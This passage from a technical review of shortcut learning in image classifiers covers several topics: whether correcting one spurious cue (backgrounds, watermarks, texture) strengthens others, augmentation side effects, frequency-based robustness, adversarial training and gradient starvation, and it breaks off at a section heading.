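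CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area, had a much larger effect. On UrbanCars it widened the background gap from −15.3 to −45.0 while narrowing the object gap from −11.2 to −4.8. This is consistent with a shift from one shortcut to the other, but CutMix may increase reliance on the background even when there is no second shortcut to suppress. It also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which has only one built-in shortcut, from 73.9% to 47.4%. The researchers' explanation is that labelling by area favours the background, which fills more of the picture than the object does.

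### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also studied naturally occurring shortcuts that networks had learned from ImageNet. One was a watermark on many of the carton photographs in the training set, a line of Chinese characters that often names a carton factory or a contact person. The carton photographs in the validation set don't have the watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of images across all classes.

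ImageNet-W is the researchers' copy of the validation set, watermarked with a semi-transparent line of Chinese text. The watermark raised the network's accuracy on cartons by 40 points, but it also made the network misclassify other things as cartons. The average probability the network assigned to "carton" across all the validation images rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

How much a watermark lowers accuracy depends a lot on its text. ImageNet-W uses the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in a row, which lowered the ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 26.6 points. The Chinese numerals from one to six lowered it by 6.1 points, and the English word "shortcut" by 6.4. The researchers chose their text because it had a larger effect and looked more like the watermarks in the training photographs, so ImageNet-W is a deliberately strong test of this shortcut.

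They then tried three augmentations, each aimed at one shortcut. The first adds random watermarks to training images. The second uses style transfer, which repaints a photograph with the textures of a painting while keeping the shapes. The third moves objects onto backgrounds from other classes. Each time, they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, as they did for the uncorrected network.

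| Training | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Watermark augmentation | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Texture augmentation | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Background augmentation | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |

The watermark gap is the change in accuracy over all classes when the watermark is added, and the carton gain is the change for cartons alone. The texture gap is the loss of accuracy on images repainted by style transfer. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between objects on backgrounds from their own class and objects on backgrounds from random classes. Values closer to zero are better in every column.

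Each augmentation reduced the harm from its own target, by 19.6 points for the watermark, 5.4 for texture and 0.5 for the background. Most of the side effects were tiny. Watermark augmentation widened the background gap by 0.15 points, and texture augmentation widened it by 0.47.

The carton gain seems to be an exception, because it rose from 30 to 36 points after both texture and background augmentation. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so six points is three images. The watermark gap, which is measured on all 50,000 images, does not clearly show the same increase. It widened by about half a point after texture augmentation but narrowed by 0.4 points after background augmentation. Li and colleagues give no error bars for these results and do not mention repeating the ImageNet runs.

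Training a whole ResNet-50 on repainted images, a more drastic correction, had larger but equally mixed effects. It almost eliminated the texture gap. The carton gain rose from 40 to 52 points, an increase of six photographs, and the background gap widened from −5.5 to −7.8. But the watermark gap over all classes narrowed from −26.6 to −17.3. Accuracy on normal images fell from 76% to 60%.

Texture augmentation could plausibly strengthen the watermark shortcut, because style transfer keeps the outlines of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them stand out more. A model can still identify cartons by the watermark when it can no longer identify them by texture. Replacing the background also leaves the watermark in place, because it lies across the carton. The ImageNet figures are compatible with this explanation, but the changes are too small and inconsistent to establish it.

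### Newer tests on pretrained networks

A pretrained encoder, such as CLIP, is a network that supplies ready-made features for a classifier. One might expect larger training sets to make such encoders less dependent on any one shortcut.

Li and colleagues compared several pretrained models and found that many did better on one shortcut but worse on another. A linear classifier on SWAG, an encoder trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did much better on drawings and other artistic versions of objects than a similar network trained only on ImageNet. But its background gap was worse, at −10.4 compared with −5.4 for the ImageNet network. Fine-tuning all of SWAG's weights on ImageNet shrank the background gap to −4.4. These models have different training histories, so comparing them can't show what happens when someone corrects one shortcut in a given model.

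Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *GRIT*, using CLIP. They took pairs of UrbanCars images that differed only in the background and measured how CLIP's features changed within each pair. They then removed the main directions of change from the features and trained a linear classifier on what was left. They did the same with pairs that differed only in the companion object. Accuracies are averaged over ten seeds.

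| Correction to CLIP's features | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| Background directions removed | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| Object directions removed | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Correcting for the background lowered accuracy by 7.6 points when only the object was misleading, as expected from the Whac-A-Mole effect. But correcting for the object raised accuracy by 8.5 points when only the background was misleading. A different correction, which penalised the classifier for giving different scores to the two images in a pair, also lowered accuracy in the first case and raised it in the second.

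Bai and colleagues don't explain this asymmetry, but two competing effects might. Mertia and colleagues found that the background and object directions in CLIP overlap, so removing one also removes part of the other and should reduce errors from both. But removing a shortcut also takes away a useful cue on images where the shortcut was right. The uncorrected classifier relied heavily on the background, so losing that cue may have outweighed the benefit of the overlap. It relied less on the object, so losing that cue should have done less harm.

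The same loss of helpful background evidence could explain some of the other results in this section. After a background correction, a misleading object can cause more errors even if the network responds to it exactly as before, because background evidence for the correct class no longer outweighs it. Alavi uses this idea to derive a simple additive rule that predicts which groups the network will do worse on.

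The effects were smaller in Alavi's own experiment with Waterbirds and a watermark than in UrbanCars, but Alavi reports how much they varied. Randomising the background when training ResNet-50s lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points when only the background was misleading. The reported spreads of these losses over five seeds were only 0.3 and 0.4. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised and to 85.8% with the watermark randomised. With CLIP, both fine-tuned and with a linear classifier, the average changes also went in the directions the rule predicted.

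In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) confirm that UrbanCars is still difficult. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet. Averaged over the two models, worst-group accuracy was 47.7% with ordinary training, 68.9% with group DRO and 65.0% with JTT. They don't give separate gaps for the background and the object, so it's unclear whether either correction increased errors from one of these shortcuts. Accuracy with ordinary training also varies widely between papers. Worst-group accuracy was about 20% in the experiments by Alavi and by Bai and colleagues, less than half of Wang and Lu's figure, so effect sizes are hard to compare across studies.

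Some encoders may not pick up the standard shortcut at all. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) planned to use Waterbirds to test whether they could remove a shortcut from three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet). They abandoned the test because the models "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". This is a brief remark in an appendix, with no accuracy figures or explanation.

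That remark does not generalise to all pretrained encoders. A linear classifier that Bai and colleagues trained on CLIP's features reached only 52.7% worst-group accuracy on their version of Waterbirds. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) found that rescaling pretrained features so that all directions varied equally made linear classifiers trained on them more robust on standard shortcut benchmarks. Rescaling would have helped little if the classifiers had already ignored the shortcuts.

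The problem also appears outside Waterbirds. *SpurLens* (2025) tested linear classifiers on the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL, a language model that accepts images. The classifiers recognised objects less reliably when the cues that usually accompany them were missing, although the effect varied greatly between classes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) removed small patches of ImageNet photographs one at a time to see which ones a model's confidence depended on. In some classes, several models relied strongly on patches outside the object, including watermarks and parts of the background. This reliance varied substantially with the training method, even between models with the same architecture.

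It remains unknown whether correcting one shortcut in DINOv2 or SigLIP makes errors from another one worse. Dhimoila and colleagues looked for only one shortcut, and a model that ignores backgrounds in Waterbirds could still rely on a watermark or a co-occurring object. Repeating Bai and colleagues' UrbanCars experiment on these encoders would test this directly.

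## Do corrections also change the response to factors that do not predict the label?

Training a network on altered images often changes its response to factors that the alterations did not target. In UrbanCars, the untargeted shortcut also predicted the label, so relying on it more could help a network predict the label. Fog, random noise and (mostly) pose do not predict the label, yet accuracy on images with these factors also rises or falls. For example, training on images with random noise lowered one network's accuracy on foggy images by 18 points and raised its accuracy on pixelated images by 17.

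### Colour, blur and cropping in ImageNet-X

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested three augmentations on ResNet-50s in the ImageNet-X experiment, where colour augmentation seemed to hurt robustness to pose. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sometimes removes all colour. Blur smooths away fine detail. Random cropping enlarges part of each photograph to full size. At the strongest setting, that part could be as small as 8% of the image.

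The plots show the factors whose error ratios (the error rate on a factor's images relative to the overall rate) changed significantly. The table gives the main results. Its last column lists the lowest and highest labels on each plot's vertical axis, which indicate only the rough size of a change.

| Augmentation | Factor | Error ratio as strength increases | Axis labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | Colour | Falls | 1.10–1.15 |
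| | Dark lighting | Falls | 1.2–1.6 |
| | Large objects | Falls | 1.2–1.4 |
| | Pose | Rises | 0.78–0.82 |
| Blur | Texture | Falls | 1.0–2.0 |
| | Subcategory | Falls | 1.00–1.75 |
| | Pose | Rises | 0.8–1.0 |
| Random cropping | Pose | Falls | 0.700–0.775 |
| | Partial view | Falls | 1.0–1.4 |
| | Pattern | Falls | 0.85–0.95 |
| | Subcategory | Rises | 1.8–2.0 |

"Subcategory" means an unusual variety within a class, and "pattern" means markings such as stripes.

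Some of these changes are expected. Colour jitter exposes the network to more colours and light levels, and cropping exposes it to more partly visible objects. Cropping should also help with "pose", because the annotators used that label for an unusual position in the frame as well as an unusual posture. The unexpected changes are the higher pose ratios after colour jitter and blur, the lower subcategory ratio after blur, and the effects of cropping on pattern and subcategory.

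The paper's account of cropping is inconsistent. The main text lists subcategory as the factor that got worse. The figure's caption instead lists small objects and backgrounds, yet also describes the same networks as robust to background and texture. It would make sense for cropping to worsen results on small objects, because it enlarges objects and so makes small ones rarer in training. The effect on backgrounds is unclear.

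The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Sixteen factors and three augmentations make 48 comparisons, so at the usual 5% threshold two or three would look significant even if no augmentation had any effect.

### Could a general change in accuracy explain the pose result?

Error ratios are relative, so even a general loss of accuracy can raise the ratio for pose. Suppose a network's overall error rate is E and stronger augmentation adds d percentage points of error to every kind of image equally. A factor with ratio r then has the new ratio

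$$r'=\frac{rE+d}{E+d}=r+(1-r)\frac{d}{E+d}.$$

Every ratio moves towards 1. Those below 1 rise and those above 1 fall.

The colour-jitter results follow this pattern. The pose ratio starts below 1 and rises, while the ratios for colour, dark lighting and large objects start above 1 and fall. If the overall error rate went from 25% to 27.5%, with the extra errors spread evenly, the pose ratio would rise from 0.78 to 0.80, which is about half the range of the plot's axis.

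The same change would lower the ratio for dark lighting only from 1.60 to about 1.55. The axis for that factor runs from 1.2 to 1.6, so the observed fall is probably a real effect of the augmentation. The unexpected improvement on large objects also looks too big to be an artefact, but large size is the main factor in only 151 images.

Blur also moves the ratios for pose, texture and subcategory towards 1. Strong blur might well make a network much worse at recognising sharp photographs, and that alone would bring the ratios closer together. Cropping mostly moves the ratios further from 1, lowering those for pose and pattern and raising the one for subcategory, as would happen if it removed errors evenly. The exception is the ratio for partial view, which starts above 1 and falls.

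The clearest effects that remain after this check are on dark lighting and partial views, which the augmentations deliberately varied. The effects on pose may be real, but error ratios can't establish that.

Another result from the same paper suggests that large side effects of this kind are uncommon. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared 209 existing models and found that overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well. Models trained with robustness methods such as CutMix followed the same pattern.

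### Training on noise

The evidence is stronger for random noise, because researchers can test the same photographs with and without each disturbance. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the results using image frequency.

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns. Wide stripes, where brightness changes slowly across the picture, are called low frequencies and make up skies, shadows and the rough layout of a scene. Narrow stripes, where brightness changes every pixel or two, are called high frequencies and make up fur, grain and sharp edges. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies.

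Gaussian noise changes each pixel by a small random amount. Its energy is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has proportionally more high-frequency content than a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with Gaussian noise added to the training images. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The last column is for AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations.

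| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 81.6% | 89.9% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 92.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
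| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |

Noise training made the network much more accurate on images with glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, none of which appeared in its training. It barely changed accuracy on zoom blur and defocus blur, and it greatly reduced accuracy on fog and altered contrast.

These accuracies cover all the test images, so they avoid the problem with error ratios. The general loss of accuracy doesn't explain the harm either. Compared with unaltered images, fog lowered accuracy by 6 points in the ordinary network and 22 in the noise-trained network. For altered contrast, the drops were 14 and 37 points.

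The same trade-off appeared with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Noise training raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered accuracy on foggy images from 57.2% to 47.4%. Accuracy on images with zoom blur stayed at about 37%.

Yin and colleagues then tested the frequency explanation more directly by adding wave patterns of equal total strength to the test images, one at a time. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network did far better at high frequencies but somewhat worse at the very lowest. With random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the noise-trained one.

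They also trained networks behind a filter that removed high frequencies from every image. This forced the networks to use low frequencies and had a similar effect to noise training. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog. When they instead filtered out some of the low frequencies on ImageNet, accuracy on fog rose from 57.2% to 64.6%.

A correction may change the response to a factor that doesn't predict the label by making the network rely more on features that the factor distorts. Fog, for example, doesn't indicate whether a photograph shows a cat or a truck, but it distorts the low frequencies, which help to distinguish the two. A network that relies more on low frequencies will lose more accuracy when fog distorts them.

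The frequency explanation has limits. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random low-frequency noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but worse at recognising objects in actual fog, although the training should have helped with fog if only frequency mattered. In the thickest fog, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

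They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not the low frequencies that make up most of a photograph. Fog noise also matches only the strength of each frequency, so it does not reproduce how real fog spreads across a picture.

The pattern may also differ between models. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture.

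### Augmentations that help with factors they did not target

Training on altered images does not always involve such a trade-off. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark includes both as corruptions. This reduced version still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, all except pixelation, and raised accuracy on altered contrast by 13 points. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy on 11 of the 12 corruptions they tested.

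Another experiment trained networks on every available corruption except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for 12 of 13 corruptions. Some of this benefit must come from similarity, since a network that has seen several kinds of blur has an advantage with a new one. Fog, which has fewer close relatives in the set, improved by only 0.6 points.

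More recent augmentations also have mixed effects. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) compared five of them by error on corrupted images and by accuracy on PACS and OfficeHome, two benchmarks that test a classifier on a style of picture missing from its training data, such as sketches.

| Training | Corruption error, CIFAR-100 | Corruption error, ImageNet | Accuracy, PACS | Accuracy, OfficeHome |
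|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1 | 69.4 | 79.8% | 68.2% |
| AugMix | 42.6 | 69.3 | 82.1% | 68.5% |
| RandAugment | 46.6 | 66.9 | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| PixMix | 35.1 | 61.5 | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| DeepAugment | 62.3 | 56.7 | 64.4% | 44.7% |
| StyleAugment | 70.9 | 75.5 | 83.7% | 64.5% |

DeepAugment, which alters photographs with an image-to-image network, performed best on corrupted ImageNet images and by far the worst on unfamiliar styles. PixMix greatly reduced errors on corrupted images, left accuracy on PACS almost unchanged and lowered it on OfficeHome.

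Yoo and Yoon argue that an augmentation improves robustness in general if some of the images it produces are very close to the originals. They argue mathematically that such images steer training towards a "flat minimum", a set of weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. DeepAugment's results on corrupted images fit this argument. Its altered images were close to the originals on ImageNet, where it improved robustness, but not on CIFAR, where it reduced robustness.

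This explanation doesn't fit every result in the table. StyleAugment produced almost no images close to the originals but had the highest accuracy on PACS, while PixMix produced some but lost 4.5 points on OfficeHome. Although the study is recent, Yoo and Yoon used older networks, a ResNet-50 and a small convolutional network, so their results don't show how large pretrained encoders would behave.

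Whether an augmentation helps also depends on the task. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models on six datasets for *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021). Colour jitter was essential for good results on two sets of artificial images in which colour was one of the factors that varied. But colour jitter lowered accuracy on microscope images of cells, even though hospitals stain their samples differently, so some robustness to colour should have helped.

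Wiles and colleagues suggest that a model wastes capacity when an augmentation doesn't match how the data vary. Alternatively, the colour of a stained cell may be evidence for the diagnosis, in which case colour jitter would hide part of a core feature.

### Why adversarial training could increase reliance on the background

Adversarial training targets a different weakness. A network can misclassify an image after a small change, often too small to see, that was calculated to cause the error. In adversarial training, a program calculates the most damaging small change to each training image, and the network trains on the changed images.

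The calculated changes are not a shortcut, since they don't predict the label. Even so, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that making a network resistant to these changes can increase its use of backgrounds. Their argument starts with a simple linear model.

The model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of features X. The core features determine Y, apart from random noise. The other features are spurious: they are correlated with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known. With unlimited data, ordinary training would therefore give the spurious features zero weight.

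In adversarial training, an attacker can add a change δ to the features, up to a limit ε. The weights θ have to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big].$$

The subscript p specifies how to measure the size of the change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all the features, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature.

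The worst possible attack pushes the prediction further from Y by ε times a measure of the size of the weights, so the expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\Big],\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Adversarial training adds a penalty on the weights that depends on the attack. The penalty is the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 attacks, the Euclidean norm of the weights for ℓ2 attacks, and the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks.

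If a spurious feature is nearly a copy of a core feature, a model can make nearly the same predictions with a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each. The table shows the penalty before it is multiplied by ε.

| Attack | Core feature only | Split between both |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the weight across more features reduces the penalty for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget among them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so splitting the weight gives no protection. In that case, the model does not benefit from using the spurious feature, which is a slightly worse predictor.

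The result for ℓ∞ changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of 1/6 contributes as much as ½ did before, and the penalty for splitting falls from 1 to 0.67. The attacker can change both features up to the same limit, but a change of a given size does less damage to the feature with larger values.

Moayeri and colleagues proved the formula for the penalty, then numerically solved examples with two core and three spurious features. They measured the share of the squared weights on the spurious features. This share grew as they allowed larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but for ℓ∞ attacks it grew only when they scaled up the spurious features.

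With very strong ℓ1 attacks, the weights became nearly equal across all features. In a model with 4 core features out of 10, the spurious features had about 60% of the squared weight. Models that used the spurious features also did worse when the researchers broke the correlation between spurious and core features.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. This simplification is reasonable for a bird and its background, but not for an object's shape and colour. The analysis also covers the average objective of adversarial training, not the results of training on a limited number of images.

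### Background reliance in adversarially trained image networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 networks that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet. The set covered ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five attack strengths for each combination.

One test used ImageNet-9, which shows objects on backgrounds from either their own class or random classes. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of background was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained on ℓ2 attacks, but for only five of the ten trained on ℓ∞ attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were random, while the one trained on the strongest ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9%.

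For Waterbirds, the researchers trained a new last layer on each network's features. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than ordinary networks between birds on their usual background and birds on the other background. They found the same tendency in five other architectures trained on ℓ2 attacks.

These networks are also worse at recognising objects in general. The ResNet-50 trained on the strongest ℓ2 attacks had 56.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training. A network with weaker information about the bird would gain more from using the background, whether or not it was spreading its weights to resist attacks. The larger gaps therefore support the prediction, but they do not show that the mechanism in the linear model caused them.

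To account for the general loss of accuracy, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. The ratio was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs. It was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to the unusual backgrounds, but ObjectNet also varies rotation and viewpoint, so greater sensitivity to pose could explain part of the difference.

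Average accuracy on corrupted images can hide opposite changes on individual corruptions. When Yin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C, its average accuracy was 3.7 points higher than an ordinary network's, but its accuracy on foggy images was 17 points lower. Its accuracy was also 5 points lower than the ordinary network's on images with altered contrast, but 9 points lower on unaltered images, so altering the contrast reduced its accuracy less than it reduced the ordinary network's.

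Moayeri and colleagues also compared adding noise to the object with adding it to the surroundings. After ℓ2 training, the networks became less sensitive to noise in the object relative to noise in the surroundings. After ℓ∞ training, this happened on a dataset with ten broad classes but not on one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are many similar classes, which would fit the condition in their linear model, but they didn't measure the scale directly.

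In a wider version of ResNet-50, however, ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced the effect of misleading backgrounds. The linear model can explain why a network would ignore a spurious feature under ℓ∞ training, but not why it would rely on one less than an ordinary network does. Lower overall accuracy might be part of the reason, since it can shrink the measured effect by itself.

A separate experiment supports the idea that a shortcut can help a network resist attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint partly predicted the class, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. The networks were more accurate under attack when the tint was a better predictor, as long as the test images had the same correlation. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain without an attack.

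### How close these experiments come to removing a shortcut

A strict test would remove a shortcut a network had learned, then measure the network's response to a factor that varied independently of the label. None of the experiments above does both.

The blur experiment in ImageNet-X comes closest to testing this. ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, which Li and colleagues treat as a shortcut, and blur removes most of it from the training images. The untargeted factor was pose, which is not an obvious clue to the label. But the experiment relies on error ratios, so its result for pose is uncertain. Colour jitter is a less direct test because nobody first established that the networks used colour as a shortcut.

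Training with Gaussian noise discourages a network from using fine detail, which predicts the label, even though the noise itself was never a shortcut. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to faint high-frequency patterns that people can hardly see, and it still reached more than 50% accuracy. A network trained on only the low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, reached more than 30%. Noise training therefore makes one source of evidence less useful and increases reliance on another, much as a shortcut correction might. Fine detail also predicts the label in new photographs, though, so it is not necessarily a shortcut.

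Adversarial training can make a network rely more on the background, although it isn't meant to remove a shortcut. The background predicts the label in ImageNet, so this research doesn't show whether the response to factors that don't predict the label changes too.

*Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how object size and position affect ImageNet models, notes that methods designed to remove shortcuts often help, but that less is known about how well they work when an object's size or location changes.

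## Why would another feature take over?

Two tendencies of ordinary training could make a network rely more on other features after it is corrected for one shortcut, even though the correction doesn't directly encourage this. Networks learn some features more readily than others, so when the easiest one stops predicting the label, the network may use the next easiest instead. Training also tends to find small weights, which makes the network base its predictions on several features. If a correction removes one of these features, the network has to rely more on the others.

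### Which cue comes next

Scimeca and colleagues looked for an order of preference among cues that predict the class equally well. In their card-sorting design, the images showed simple shapes on a black background, and colour, scale, shape and orientation each identified the class. They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, repeating each run ten times with different starting weights.

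All three networks preferred colour. The fully connected network and the transformer followed colour on nearly 100% of the test images and scored 33.3% on each other cue, which is what a network would score if it ignored that cue. The ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Preferences were weaker on photographs of faces, but all three networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age.

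The researchers then removed the dominant cue, colour, by varying it at random in the training images, as a developer would by covering colour variation in the data. Scale became the dominant cue, and for face images gender did. The remaining cues kept their order, so the original ranking correctly predicted which one would take over.

These networks were trained from scratch without a useful colour cue, so the experiment is more like retraining a model than repairing a finished one. Accuracy per cue shows only which cue determines the answer, so the response to scale itself may not have grown.

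To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn to classify by it with less than 1% error on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. The networks preferred the cues in this same order.

The researchers connect complexity to preference through an earlier theoretical result. If someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f is at most roughly

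$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Simple functions can therefore correspond to far more settings of the weights than complex ones, and training is more likely to end at one of them. In a further test, the researchers took ResNet-20s that classified by shape, scale or orientation, shifted their weights in random directions and resumed training. The larger the shift, the more the retrained networks relied on colour.

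As in DiagViB-6, however, the ranking may depend on the values the researchers chose for each cue.

### Easy features can beat better predictors

In ordinary photographs, features differ both in how reliably they indicate the label and in how easily a network can extract them from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two properties, calling the first predictivity and the second availability.

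Researchers generated data with a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most equally reliable. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its values by a larger factor than the core feature's. They then compared each network's use of the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier for the same data, since some use of a correlated feature can be statistically justified. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature.

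The same thing happened with a ResNet-18 and simple images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied on it too much, even if it predicted the label less well. This may be one reason networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object.

Hermann and colleagues also altered the availability of the background in Waterbirds. They enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background. Each change made networks better at recognising birds on misleading backgrounds.

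According to the researchers, only the relative amplification of the features matters. If so, a correction that makes the background harder to use also makes an unchanged watermark easier to use by comparison. The replacement would then depend on both how prominent and how reliable each feature is, and a large, obvious feature could take over from a more reliable one.

### How one feature can starve another

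Training changes a weight only as long as doing so reduces the loss. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usual loss on an image is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the score in favour of the right class. In a linear classifier, each training step changes the weight on feature j by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i\,x_{ij}}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of that feature in image i. An image that the classifier is unsure about has m = 0, so its contribution has a multiplier of 0.5. Once the background has raised m to 5, the multiplier is 0.007. The image then contributes about 75 times less to learning the watermark, or the bird.

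If a correction makes the background uninformative, m stays near zero until the network learns another predictive feature. The watermark now receives the training signal that the background would have used up. This does not strengthen a feature that is independent of the label, because its contributions from the two classes cancel out on average.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network to tell the two animals apart. It classified every altered test photograph correctly but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. The animals' shapes were still visible in the training photographs, but brightness alone was enough for the network to fit the training data.

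They also proved a limit on what a simple network learns about a rarer feature. Suppose every image in one class has a common feature, 10% of them also have a rare one, and images in the other class have neither. If training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about images with the common feature, its confidence about an image with only the rare feature is at most 72%. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that different classes initially activate different units of the network.

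Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more formal definition. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature i in the training data and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature j. They proved that this holds for two overlapping features when feature i is the stronger. Read in the other direction, the result says that weakening the stronger feature increases the response to the weaker one, which is upward sensitivity transfer.

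But the theorem concerns small changes in a feature's strength, not removing the feature completely. It also assumes two classes, features that overlap only slightly, and a network that behaves almost linearly during training. Its "features" are mathematical directions in the network's response to the training set, and a single direction could combine the background and the watermark.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour agreed with the label 80–90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores instead of large weights, reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

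The network trained with spectral decoupling still responded to colour. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colour, it followed colour about as often as the ordinary network did. But it had also learned the digits, so colour had kept the ordinary network from learning digits it could have learned. Because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, this is better evidence that one feature can block the learning of another than that spectral decoupling is an effective remedy.

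Starvation does not always prevent a network from learning other features. The Waterbirds networks that Kirichenko and colleagues tested still held information about the bird. In such a network, another feature could gain influence without being learned from scratch.

### Does an easy cue suppress the others or just outweigh them?

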